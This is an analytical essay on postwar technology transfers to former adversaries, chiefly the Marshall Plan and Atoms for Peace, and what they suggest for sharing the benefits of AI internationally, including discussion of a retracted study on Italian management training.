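# Lessons from Technology Transfer to Former Adversaries for Sharing the Benefits of AI

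## What was shared, with whom, and what is proposed for AI

Since 1945, powerful states have several times given money, machinery, training and nuclear technology to countries they had recently fought or still regarded as rivals. The United States aided West Germany, Italy and Japan after the Second World War, and from the 1950s it offered civil nuclear technology to much of the non-communist world. The Soviet Union helped build up Chinese industry in the 1950s, before the two governments fell out. Some recipients became lasting partners of their donors, others became their competitors in world markets, and a few built nuclear weapons or turned hostile. Historians and political scientists still disagree about when giving a state a new capability makes it a partner or a threat.

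The question has come up again for artificial intelligence, because so few countries control the technology. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes how quickly other countries can lose access to it. The AI company Anthropic announced that it was extending its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Within days, leaders at the G7 summit were discussing how to restore access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, and Washington later lifted the restriction. China is making its own offers to developing countries, and Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide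 AI*, report that 29 countries signed an agreement with it to found a cooperation body in Shanghai. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to discuss the technology's risks and benefits.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues on moral grounds that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It leaves open how to deliver that benefit, which it treats as an empirical question, and past transfers are some of the only evidence available. Other writers start from safety. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario with recommendations, humanity delays until 2040 any AI that surpasses humans in every way, makes all AI research public and lets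 dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Evaluating such a plan requires a view on what recipients tend to do with what they receive.

Researchers already draw on nuclear history when they think about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, and of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Those episodes concern secrecy and control. Describing what happened after governments decided to share nuclear technology requires some different terms.

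### Terms

A *capability transfer* gives another state equipment, materials, training or know-how that lets it do something it could not do before. For example, the United States supplied Pakistan with a 5-megawatt research reactor, which became the hub for a group of physics, chemistry and engineering laboratories, according to Mustafa's history of the programme.

*Know-how* is the skill to design and make a thing, as distinct from having the finished product. The United States began training foreign scientists at Argonne Laboratory's School of Nuclear Science and Engineering within a year of President Eisenhower's 1953 speech launching the Atoms for Peace programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. The scientists took home the know-how they gained there, whether or not their governments ever bought a reactor.

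A *former adversary* is a state that was a recent wartime enemy or declared rival of the giver when the transfer began, as western Germany was for the United States in 1948. "Recent" is broad enough here to include Japan when it received American nuclear help in the 1950s, although it had already signed a security treaty with the United States.

*Dual-use technology* has both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the same definition in its summary of EU export law. Nuclear energy is the standard example. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US government commissioned in 1946, said that work on peaceful atomic energy and work on bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

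*Conditions* are what the recipient must do, or not do, to receive a transfer and keep receiving it. For instance, the 1954 American law that opened up nuclear exports allowed them only to countries that promised not to use the goods to develop weapons.

A promise of that kind is hard to trust without *safeguards*, which are accounting, inspections and other checks that shared technology or material stays in permitted use. American export policy in the 1950s "ordinarily" required recipients to send used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium, to the United States for processing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, says its safeguards are meant to deter the spread of weapons by detecting misuse early. Somebody still has to act on any misuse these safeguards detect.

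Finally, a *revocable transfer* is one the giver can stop or withdraw after it has begun, such as the access to Mythos that foreign users lost in June 2026. Many transfers are only partly revocable. For example, a reactor supplier can stop delivering fuel, but it cannot take back what the recipient's engineers have learned.

### Partner, rival or threat

Three outcomes recur in the cases. A *lasting partner* keeps cooperating with the giver in trade and defence for decades. A *commercial rival* takes markets from the giver's companies, using abilities that the transfer helped to create. A *military threat* either builds weapons that the giver wanted to prevent or becomes hostile to the giver. These categories are a rough way to compare very different programmes, not an established scheme from the historical literature. The last is especially wide, since it includes India, which tested a nuclear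 device in 1974 without becoming an enemy of the United States.

A state can also be both an ally and a competitor. In the 1980s, Japan was a treaty ally of the United States and the competitor that American car and memory chip manufacturers feared most. Whether this outcome counts as a success depends on what the giver wanted, so a government that wanted a stable ally in Asia will judge it differently from a chip company.

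Whether a country counts as a partner or an adversary also depends on when it is judged. In 1978 Iran had a contract to buy eight American reactors, and the Carter administration was trying to add a clause on reprocessing their fuel. A year later the Islamic Revolution ended the deal and the relationship, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s Iran bought parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, according to Polish Radio. An observer in 1978 would have classed Iran as a partner. A change of regime altered that, which is a reason for caution about crediting or blaming the technology for what followed.

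### Which recipients had been enemies

Most of the money from the Marshall Plan, the American programme that financed European recovery from 1948, went to countries other than former enemies, though popular accounts often present the plan as generosity to a defeated foe. The figures below, for April 1948 to June 1952, come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018).

| Recipient | Position in the war | Aid (millions of dollars) |
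|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ally | 3,189.8 |
| France | Ally, under German occupation 1940–44 | 2,713.6 |
| Italy | Enemy until 1943 | 1,508.8 |
| West Germany | Enemy | 1,390.6 |
| Netherlands | Ally, under German occupation 1940–45 | 1,083.5 |
| Austria | Part of Germany 1938–45 | 677.8 |
| All recipients | | 13,325.8 |

Britain and France together received about 44% of Marshall Plan aid, while the former enemies, Italy, West Germany and Austria, received about 27%. The table somewhat understates American help to the Germans, who also received relief through a separate programme for occupied areas, but the overall proportions are still clear. The foreword to the Marshall Foundation's *The Marshall Plan* (2014) refers to "recent enemies" in Western Europe and lists among the plan's accomplishments a European framework into which Germany and Italy could return. On that reading, the former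 enemies joined a programme whose largest recipients were already allies.

The best-known recipients of Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States spread civil nuclear technology, are India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran, because of what their nuclear programmes later became. None of them had been an enemy of the United States. The United States courted India largely for fear that it would drift towards the communist bloc, and American officials worried more generally that the Soviet Union would win over developing countries by offering nuclear help first. These cases are good evidence about how recipients of dual-use technology behave in general, and about what happens when two great powers compete to supply uncommitted states, but they provide little evidence about reconciliation with an enemy. Japan, a former enemy, is the important exception. It was among the earliest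 countries to receive American funds for a research reactor, according to a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Under a strict definition, the United States shared technology with only a few former adversaries: West Germany, Italy, Austria, Japan and, later, China, after two decades of open hostility. With so few cases, it is hard to draw general lessons. A worse problem is that West Germany, Austria and Japan were under occupation when large-scale American help began, so the effects of the help are hard to separate from those of the occupation.

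### What sharing AI would mean

For AI, the usual term is *benefit sharing*. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. The paper groups the options by what is shared, and a shorter summary with the same title, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives examples of each.

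The first option is to share development resources, meaning the computing power, data, skilled people and training methods a country could use to build its own AI. Governments might pool computing power, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. The second is to share access to finished systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. The third is to share financial proceeds, perhaps through a global fund that buys stock in AI companies and distributes the dividends.

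Each option has a rough counterpart in the earlier record. Development resources resemble the training at Argonne and raise the same worry, since they add most to what the recipient can do alone and are hard to take back. Money resembles Marshall aid, and Dennis and her co-authors consider it the most flexible form for recipients, although it may do little for a country that wants a part in developing the technology. Access is harder to match to a precedent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a foreign customer within hours. But the classification also counts open-weight models as access. Their trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them, and no one can withdraw them once people have copied them. For a government worried about misuse, this difference between kinds of access may matter more than the differences between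 the three options.

Dennis and colleagues also find that advocates have different motives. Some want faster growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to have technological self-determination, and some want advantages for the leading AI states, such as stronger partnerships or wider adherence to safety rules. These aims can conflict, because an arrangement that leaves the recipient dependent on the giver defeats the purpose of self-determination, but American or Chinese diplomats might favor it mainly for that dependence.

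The AI debate also distinguishes benefit sharing from *power sharing*. Power sharing significantly changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, while benefit sharing, in this narrower sense, leaves it much as it was. Ordinary development aid funded by AI profits is clearly benefit sharing. A payment so large that it transforms the recipient's economy, and that the giver cannot take back, is a borderline case, even though it is also only money. The distinction depends on *relative gains*, meaning how much one state gains compared with the other, rather than on how much each gains.

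The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, but it affects what a state would agree to in return. A state that agreed to stop its own advanced AI programme would be giving up a source of power, and it might reasonably refuse if the benefits it got in exchange could later be cancelled by the other side. The AI Futures Project openly accepts redistributing power, since its plan lets companies around the world reach the frontier. Less ambitious proposals are mostly meant to share only benefits, but they may not always succeed, because a transfer can become a source of power years later. For example, American officials who sold India material for a research reactor in 1955 did not suspect that its nuclear programme was heading towards a weapon.

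### Three explanations

Three views of the historical record compete, and each has a programme that seems to support it. The first is that sharing makes partners, because a state that prospers with another's help, on terms both have accepted, gains a stake in the relationship and keeps to it. The Marshall Plan is the favourite example. The second is that civil technology helps recipients arm themselves, because peaceful equipment and training bring them closer to a weapon whatever they have promised. Critics of Atoms for Peace have long argued this. The third is that the *security settlement* determines the outcome, meaning the occupation, alliance, troop presence and guarantees that govern the recipient's defence. Its proponents mainly cite postwar Japan.

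Someone who holds the security-settlement view can agree that Marshall aid did some good and that reactors make bombs easier to build. The views differ on a recipient that obtains the technology but still provides its own defence, with no foreign garrison or protector. China was in that position when American technology began to reach it in the 1970s, and it would be in the same position in any bargain over AI.

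## The Marshall Plan and the view that sharing makes partners

People who argue that sharing makes partners usually start from the Marshall Plan. In 1947 Western Europe was short of food, coal and dollars, and the Communists were the largest party in France. Ten years later the region was richer than it had ever been, and West Germany and Italy were American allies and founding members of the European Economic Community.

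Supporters of the view argue that the plan led to that result in four steps. Aid restores growth by paying for the food, fuel and machinery that a ruined country cannot afford to import. Growth then weakens extremist parties, which win votes from hardship. George Marshall, the secretary of state, made this point in the June 1947 Harvard speech that launched the idea, describing his policy as directed "against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". Meanwhile, the recipients have to run the programme together, so their officials get used to settling disputes by negotiation. Finally, as trade grows, each country gains customers, suppliers and credit that it would lose by turning hostile.

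The historian Michael Hogan made this case most fully in *The Marshall Plan* (1987). He describes an American attempt to rebuild Western Europe as one large market like the American one, and judges it a great success. In AI policy, Justen cites the plan in *Sharing the AI Windfall* as a precedent for sharing AI benefits strategically, arguing that it strengthened American alliances, created markets for American goods and steadied a region that might otherwise have produced new conflicts.

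### How the plan worked

Congress passed the plan in April 1948 and authorised about $5 billion for the first year, with smaller sums in later years. The whole programme came to roughly $130 billion in 2010 dollars, or around 5% of American GDP in 1948, according to UCLA Economics' *Infrastructure, Development and the Marshall Plan*. About nine-tenths of the aid was grants and the rest was loans. West Germany had to pay back more than most. Under a debt settlement signed in London in 1953, it agreed to repay about $1.2 billion of the roughly $3.2 billion in American aid of all kinds it had received since the war.

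Most of the aid reached Europe as goods, and the way importers paid for them gave Washington a second source of influence. Suppose that in 1950 a French farm cooperative ordered a $2,000 tractor from a manufacturer in Illinois. The US government paid the manufacturer in dollars, which saved France's scarce dollars for other uses. The cooperative still paid for the tractor, but in francs, and its 700,000 francs went into a special account at the Bank of France as *counterpart funds*. The French government could spend 95% of this money, or 665,000 francs, only on projects that American officials approved. The United States kept the other 5% for its own costs and purchases.

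Governments used the money differently. Britain used most of it to pay off public debt. France put much of it into electricity, coal and railways under its national investment plan. West Germany lent it to industry through a new public bank, the Kreditanstalt für Wiederaufbau, which lent the money out again as it was repaid.

Each recipient signed an agreement with the United States in which it promised to stabilise its currency, balance its budget as soon as practicable, maintain a realistic exchange rate and work with the other recipients to lower trade barriers. It also had to publish regular accounts of how it used the aid. Under the American law, the plan's administrator was to withhold goods that a recipient would use to make products for export to the Soviet bloc, if Washington would have refused to license the export of those products from the United States.

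The Americans also insisted that the Europeans divide the money among themselves. Sixteen countries set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in Paris in April 1948. That summer their delegations questioned one another about their import plans, and then a committee of four proposed the shares. The members quarrelled so much that in 1949 they asked two officials to settle the division, and afterwards they kept the shares more or less fixed. Because they stopped bargaining over the aid after two rounds, the process is weaker evidence of a habit of cooperation than the plan's admirers sometimes suggest. But the OEEC later negotiated the removal of import quotas within Europe, and in 1950 its members founded the European Payments Union, a clearing system that let them trade without settling every bill in dollars or gold.

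West Germany soon tested the new system. Its imports surged after the Korean War began in 1950, and by the autumn it had used up its credit in the union. The other members sent two experts to examine its finances, lent it $120 million and let it pause its removal of import quotas, while the West German government tightened credit at home. West Germany repaid the loan early in 1951, ahead of schedule. Five years after the war, countries that Germany had occupied were helping to rescue its trade, and a German government was accepting their advice. This episode probably fits the third step of the argument better than any other in the plan's history.

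### Machines and study trips

Much of the aid paid for goods that Europe soon used up, such as grain, coal and cotton. Machinery and vehicles made up roughly a sixth of the aid, and included equipment that few European factories had. For example, Fiat bought American machine tools for its car plants in Turin, and the Cornigliano steelworks near Genoa installed a modern mill for rolling wide steel strip, with advice from the American steelmaker Armco.

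Transfers of know-how cost much less. In 1948 Paul Hoffman, a former head of the carmaker Studebaker who ran the plan's American agency, agreed with the British government to send teams from British industry to see how American factories worked. A typical team brought together managers, technicians and shop-floor workers from one industry, toured American plants for several weeks and then published a report. Other countries followed, and by the end of 1951 more than 6,000 Europeans had made such trips, at a cost of about $30 million, well under 1% of all Marshall aid. Congress then set aside about $100 million more for raising European productivity, and the work continued after the plan had ended.

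For several years, the best-known evidence that this programme worked came from *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019). The paper compared Italian companies that had sent managers to the United States or received American machines with companies that had applied for help but lost it when the US government unexpectedly cut the budget. The cut supposedly limited the programme to five provinces for reasons unrelated to the companies, so those left out could serve as a comparison group. Giorcelli reported that companies that sent managers did better for at least fifteen years, that the gains from machines levelled off, and that the two forms of help worked best together.

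The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on December 1, 2026. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers: Comment* (2026), published alongside the retraction, Cantoni reported finding no evidence that 1,275 managers had made the trips or that the programme was limited to five provinces, and could not find the company records in the archives that the paper cited. According to Ansell's summary of the comment in *Performing the Social Sciences* (2026), there were probably about 360 managers, and one of the five provinces, Monza, was not a province in the 1950s. The journal had asked for proof and received ten images of documents. A font specialist it hired concluded that at least nine contained text from the digital era (Daily Bruin, *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues*, 2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction.

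The programme and the trips were real, but the effect sizes in the paper no longer count as evidence. They had seemed to answer a question that matters for any transfer of technology. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026), the paper concluded that training managers produced more durable gains than buying machinery alone. That may still be true, but there is no longer a measurement of it from postwar Italy, and anyone who has cited the Marshall Plan to show that gains from know-how last longer than gains from equipment needs another example.

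*Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, by Bianchi and Giorcelli, also needs care because it shares an author with the retracted paper. It compared Italian provinces that received larger and smaller reconstruction grants. Provinces that could modernise more of their roads, railways and other infrastructure had larger increases in farm output, especially of perishable crops, which spoil if they travel slowly. More industrial companies also started up there, and the workforce moved further into industry and services. The mechanism is plausible, and the retraction does not extend to this study. However, Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) reports that other economists have begun to question more of the shared author's work online, and that she had not yet responded. It seems wise not to rely much on the provincial data until someone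 has checked them independently.

Even if the data are sound, a comparison between provinces cannot show how much the plan helped Italy as a whole. Some of the new companies in a well-funded province might otherwise have opened in the province next door, in which case the grants moved some growth between provinces and added less to the national total.

### Whether the money or the conditions mattered

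The longer-running debate among economic historians does not depend on either study. Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984) that recovery was well under way before the first Marshall shipment. By the end of 1947, industrial production in Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands was near or above its 1938 level, though Germany was a major exception. Milward saw the crisis of 1947 as a dollar shortage caused by rapid investment, not by economic collapse. Aid let European countries keep buying American machinery without cutting other imports. He calculated that most recipients could have bought the same machinery with their own dollars if they had imported less food and other consumer goods. France and the Netherlands were the main countries that could not.

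The calculation is a good answer to the claim that the plan saved Europe from economic ruin, but a less convincing description of what governments could have done. The French bread ration fell to 200 grams a day in the autumn of 1947, lower than under German occupation, and large strikes followed. A cabinet that cut food imports further to buy machine tools might not have lasted long.

J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* (1991), agreed with Milward that the money was too small to explain the boom. Aid came to less than 3% of the recipients' combined national income between 1948 and 1951, and less than a fifth of their investment. In Italy it averaged 2.3% of GDP, according to UCLA Economics. By a rough calculation, aid worth 2.5% of national income would have added about 0.6 percentage points to annual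 growth if every dollar had gone into additional investment and four dollars of investment raised yearly output by one dollar. That would have been useful, but Western Europe was growing several times faster than that.

De Long and Eichengreen thought the conditions attached to Marshall aid did more than the money. After the First World War, European governments had let workers, employers and taxpayers fight over who should bear the cost of the war, and the results included inflation, price controls and stalled investment. De Long and Eichengreen thought the same could have happened after 1945. They pointed to Argentina, a rich country in the 1940s that chose heavy controls and fell behind, as an example of how Western Europe might have turned out. Marshall aid reduced the sacrifices each group had to make, while its conditions pushed governments towards balanced budgets, stable money and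 freer trade. In France, for example, American officials delayed the release of counterpart funds in 1948 until a new government had committed to putting the budget in order.

This argument is about what would have happened otherwise, and it rests on comparisons and episodes, some of which point the other way. Italy made its decisive break with inflation in 1947, before the plan's conditions existed. It did so along lines set by Luigi Einaudi, the governor of its central bank, as *Italian Economic Reconstruction and the Marshall Plan* recounts in discussing the work of the historian Rolf Petri. In 1949 the Americans wanted Italy to spend more on investment, and the Italian government largely ignored them. Britain nationalized its steel industry while receiving more Marshall aid than any other country. The conditions seem to have helped governments that already wanted to do roughly what Washington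 asked, and to have had much less effect on the others.

West Germany, the most important former enemy, fits neither account well. Industrial production in the American and British occupation zones rose by about half between June and December 1948, before many Marshall goods had arrived. Most historians give much of the credit to the new currency introduced that June and to Ludwig Erhard, the German economics director for the two zones, who lifted many price controls at the same time. Others trace the upturn to transport repairs in 1947. The currency reform was the kind of policy change that De Long and Eichengreen have in mind, but the occupying powers imposed it and could have done so without offering any aid.

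Helge Berger and Albrecht Ritschl, in *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947–52* (1995), suggested that the plan helped West Germany in a different way, by changing what its neighbours would tolerate. France had wanted to separate the industrial Ruhr from Germany and limit German steel production. The countries Germany had occupied also had large claims against it for reparations and unpaid debts. American aid gave them a reason to accept a German recovery and defer those claims, and the London settlement of 1953 later reduced what West Germany owed. If Berger and Ritschl are right, aid to Germany's victims helped turn West Germany into a partner. That would also explain how the plan could do a great deal for former enemies while giving them only about a quarter of its money.

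### The offer to the Soviet Union

Marshall's speech did not exclude the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, had advised opening the offer to all of Europe so that Moscow would be blamed if the continent split. American officials did not expect the Soviet government to accept, and many in Congress would probably have opposed the plan if it had. The British and French foreign ministers privately told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse.

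Moscow at first considered taking part. Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky, in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (1994), used Soviet archives to reconstruct the decision. One Soviet economist advised that the United States was offering credit mainly to avoid a slump at home, which suggested that Moscow could bargain for good terms. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov arrived in Paris in late June 1947 with about a hundred advisers, and the size of the delegation suggests that he had not come just to walk out. His instructions were to ask how much money was available, to propose that each country submit its own list of needs, and to resist any scheme that interfered in the economies of Eastern Europe or used German resources before the Soviet Union had received its reparations.

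Britain and France proposed a joint committee that would survey each country's resources and draw up a common programme. Molotov, who had come intending to resist such a plan, rejected it and left on July 2. Moscow first told the Eastern European governments to attend the next conference and disrupt it, then changed its mind and told them to stay away. Czechoslovakia had already accepted its invitation. Stalin summoned its leaders and told them he would regard attendance as an act against the Soviet Union, and Czechoslovakia withdrew on July 10.

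Molotov refused the terms that people who hold the partnership view value most. Common planning, published accounts and open trade were supposed to build trust among the recipients. Stalin saw them as a way for the United States to find out how weak the Soviet economy was, which he wanted to hide, and to draw Eastern Europe away from him. The second fear was justified, since American planners hoped that trade with the West would loosen Soviet control. Governments that already leaned towards Washington could therefore accept the terms, but they were intolerable to the Soviet government, whose hostility mattered most.

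The division of Europe deepened quickly afterwards. In September 1947 the Soviet Union founded the Cominform to direct European Communist parties, and those in France and Italy supported a wave of strikes that autumn. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Soviet Union began blockading Berlin that June, days after the currency reform in the western zones, and in January 1949 the Soviet bloc set up its own economic organisation, Comecon. The plan did not cause all of this, as Soviet control over Poland, Romania and Bulgaria was already tight. But Parrish and Narinsky's documents support the view that the plan persuaded Stalin to give up on cooperation with the West and consolidate what he held. Benn Steil, in *The Marshall Plan* (2018), goes further, arguing that the plan made an American military alliance necessary, since France would not accept West Germany's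 recovery without protection against both Germany and the Soviet Union.

### Output and political alignment

People who cite the Marshall Plan as a success often fail to separate the claim that it raised output from the claim that it brought the recipients into lasting political alignment with the United States. The first claim is reasonably well supported. Milward, De Long and Eichengreen disagree about how much the aid did, but they all think it had some effect, and all their evidence is consistent with a modest direct effect plus some help with difficult reforms.

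The claim about alignment is much harder to support. If growth weakened the extremes, Communist parties should have shrunk as their countries grew richer. The West German party did shrink, from 5.7% of the vote in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953. The French party still had about a quarter of the vote in 1956. The Italian party grew through the boom, from 19% in 1946 to 23% in 1953 and 34% in 1976, although by then its leaders had come to accept Italy's membership of NATO. War experience may explain more of the Italian pattern than income does. Nicola Fontana, Tommaso Nannicini and Guido Tabellini found in *Historical Roots of Political Extremism* (2023) that the Communists did better where the German occupation had lasted longer, and that the difference persisted for decades.

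The Italian election of April 1948 is the example most often given of aid defeating Communism. The Christian Democrats won with 48.5% of the vote, against 31% for the alliance of Communists and Socialists. But Congress had passed the plan only two weeks earlier, so growth from it cannot have influenced the result. The result may owe something to earlier relief shipments, the prospect of more, Marshall's public warning that Italy would get nothing if the left won, and secret American payments to the Christian Democrats. This is evidence that a giver can influence an election by threatening to withhold aid, but it is little help in judging whether prosperity makes people moderate.

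The amount of aid a country received is also a poor predictor of its later alliances. The table lists Milward's figures for the first full year of aid alongside each country's position in the Cold War.

| Recipient | Aid as share of national income, 1948–49 (%) | Position in the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 14.0 | Neutral from 1955 |
| Netherlands | 10.8 | NATO from 1949 |
| Ireland | 7.8 | Neutral |
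| France | 6.5 | NATO from 1949 |
| Italy | 5.3 | NATO from 1949 |
| West Germany | 2.9 | NATO from 1955 |
| United Kingdom | 2.4 | NATO from 1949 |
| Sweden | 0.3 | Neutral |

Two of the three countries that depended most on the aid stayed out of the American alliance, while West Germany, which rearmed within NATO, had received relatively little. Spain got no Marshall aid, yet in 1953 it agreed to host American bases. These cases are far from a proper test, since Austria promised neutrality to get Soviet troops out and Ireland stayed out of NATO because of its quarrel with Britain over Northern Ireland. All three neutrals also traded freely with the West and never became hostile to it, so they were economic partners, which may be all that a giver wants. But the table shows no sign that more aid led to closer alignment in defence.

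Economists have studied the plan's effect on production far more than its effect on loyalty. The closest quantitative evidence comes from later programmes. In *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2014), Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood compared opinion surveys across countries that received different amounts of American aid for treating HIV, and found that more aid went with a markedly better opinion of the United States. This supports the idea that recipients notice generosity. But the programme was visible and saved lives, and the countries it helped had mostly not been enemies of the United States. Favourable survey answers also commit a government to very little.

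Even a good survey from the 1950s could not separate the effects of the aid on the former enemies from those of the occupation. Even without the aid, West Germany had a strong reason to side with the United States, because Soviet troops were just across the border.

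## Atoms for Peace and the view that civil technology arms its recipients

Most Marshall aid was goods with no particular military use. Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, gave other countries reactors, nuclear materials and training that could also help them build a bomb, and India used them to build one. People who believe that civil technology arms its recipients usually begin their argument with this programme.

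Those who hold this view argue first that a civil nuclear programme makes weapons cheaper to develop. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A reactor that burns uranium also produces plutonium, and a civil programme pays for the reactor, the laboratories and the engineers, who can later work on weapons. It also gives a government an innocent reason to order special metals, pumps and remote-handling equipment, which makes military purchases harder to spot. Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator in the 1970s, called nuclear energy programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) quotes this claim and disputes it.

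Civil nuclear help could change what a government wants as well as what it can do. Peter Lavoy, in his history of Atoms for Peace for the Arms Control Association, writes that cheap foreign help let nuclear enthusiasts persuade their leaders that reactors and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, were feasible. A successful civil programme also has a budget and a reputation, and its director, who has access to the prime minister, may one day recommend building a bomb.

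The supplier tends to overestimate its control over how the recipient uses the technology. It has the recipient's promise and perhaps some inspectors, but it also wants to sell reactors and keep a friendly government happy, so it has reasons not to check too closely.

### From secrecy to sharing

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made information about nuclear weapons, materials or power secret from the moment anyone produced it. The law shut out even Britain and Canada, although both had worked on the wartime bomb and the Americans had promised to share the results with them, according to Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014). The United States also tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium.

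In 1946, the United States offered conditionally to give up its atomic monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, issued that March, concluded that no country could be trusted to develop atomic power alone, since even a mainly peaceful programme might yield material for bombs. It proposed an international authority to manage nuclear activities worldwide. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations in June, added a rule that violators would be punished and that no great power could veto the punishment. He also insisted that the United States keep its nine bombs until the system worked.

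The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, also refused to put any part of the Soviet economy under foreign control, much as Molotov did when he rejected the Marshall Plan a year later. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure overdetermined because the two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, so better drafting would probably not have saved the plan.

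Secrecy did not work for long either. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from its spies, and Britain tested one in 1952. By the time Eisenhower spoke to the United Nations in December 1953, American officials expected Moscow would soon be able to offer reactors to other countries.

Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material each contribute some of it to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity. He also meant the plan to draw Moscow into arms control talks. He wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. *Atoms for Peace after 50 Years*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the powers never set up this shared pool. American help instead went directly to other governments.

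After Congress opened up nuclear exports in August 1954, the United States soon had cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. A typical early agreement let the recipient lease up to six kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, in fuel enriched to no more than 20%. This fuel was enough for a small research reactor but unsuitable for a bomb. The United States also offered up to $350,000 towards the reactor. In the 1960s it became less careful and exported research fuel enriched to more than 90%, which is weapons grade.

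The same effort included the training at Argonne and Washington's declassification of hundreds of nuclear studies. Washington also advertised the effort with an exhibition in New Delhi in late 1955, which featured a reactor diagram thirty feet high and drew nearly two million visitors.

The IAEA opened in 1957 with two tasks that can conflict. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Offering help gave countries a reason to join and accept inspectors. But the agency could inspect only what a government agreed to open, and the Soviet Union and its allies refused to open their facilities. An agency that also promotes nuclear energy may be slow to accuse a member, but the IAEA's early problems came more from a lack of authority than from reluctance to use it.

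### Why suppliers competed

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) traces the decision to share nuclear technology to the rivalry between the American and Soviet blocs. Soviet propaganda presented the United States as interested only in atomic destruction, a tactic the paper calls *competitive shaming*. Washington launched Atoms for Peace partly to keep the loyalty of its allies and attract new ones, and Moscow responded by *outbidding*, offering nuclear help of its own. Both powers then saw that their help could make other countries too independent, so they turned to *cooperation between the rival blocs* and set up the IAEA to limit that risk.

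Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), pays more attention to smaller suppliers. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could all build reactors by the early 1950s and had few qualms about selling them. Gheorghe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union entered the market largely because they could not stop it and hoped to influence what buyers received. The American directive of March 1955 fits Colgan and Miller's explanation better than Gheorghe's. Its aims, as Lavoy lists them, were to maintain American leadership, reduce Soviet influence and secure foreign uranium and thorium. They did not include preventing the spread of weapons.

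Competition among suppliers weakened the terms of sale, whatever their motives. A buyer with several possible suppliers can ask for a lower price, a larger reactor and looser rules, each of which can help a weapons programme. A lower price leaves money for military work, a larger reactor makes more plutonium, and looser rules make that plutonium easier to use in weapons. A supplier that insists on strict inspections risks losing the contract to one that does not. Suppliers face this pressure even without an auction, because they know the buyer can go elsewhere.

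Gheorghe argues that only a cartel can prevent this, and that the great powers could not form one while their rivalry was intense. In 1975, the year after India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union began organising the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of the two most dangerous technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Seven states built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

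These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The first seven include the United States, which had no foreign market to buy from, and Britain, which drew on its part in the American wartime project. The states with the greatest resources and ambitions would probably have built weapons first under any export rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, so it is hard to tell how much the cartel contributed to the later slowdown. Gheorghe's account of how buyers bargain is more convincing, and India is the best example.

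### India

India set up an atomic energy commission in 1948 under the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was good at making suppliers compete. In 1951 he signed an agreement with France to develop a reactor, and Indian officials told other Western governments enough about it to keep them interested. A British diplomat worried that Britain was running "a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided the design for India's first research reactor, Apsara, on terms that gave India more control than the French had offered.

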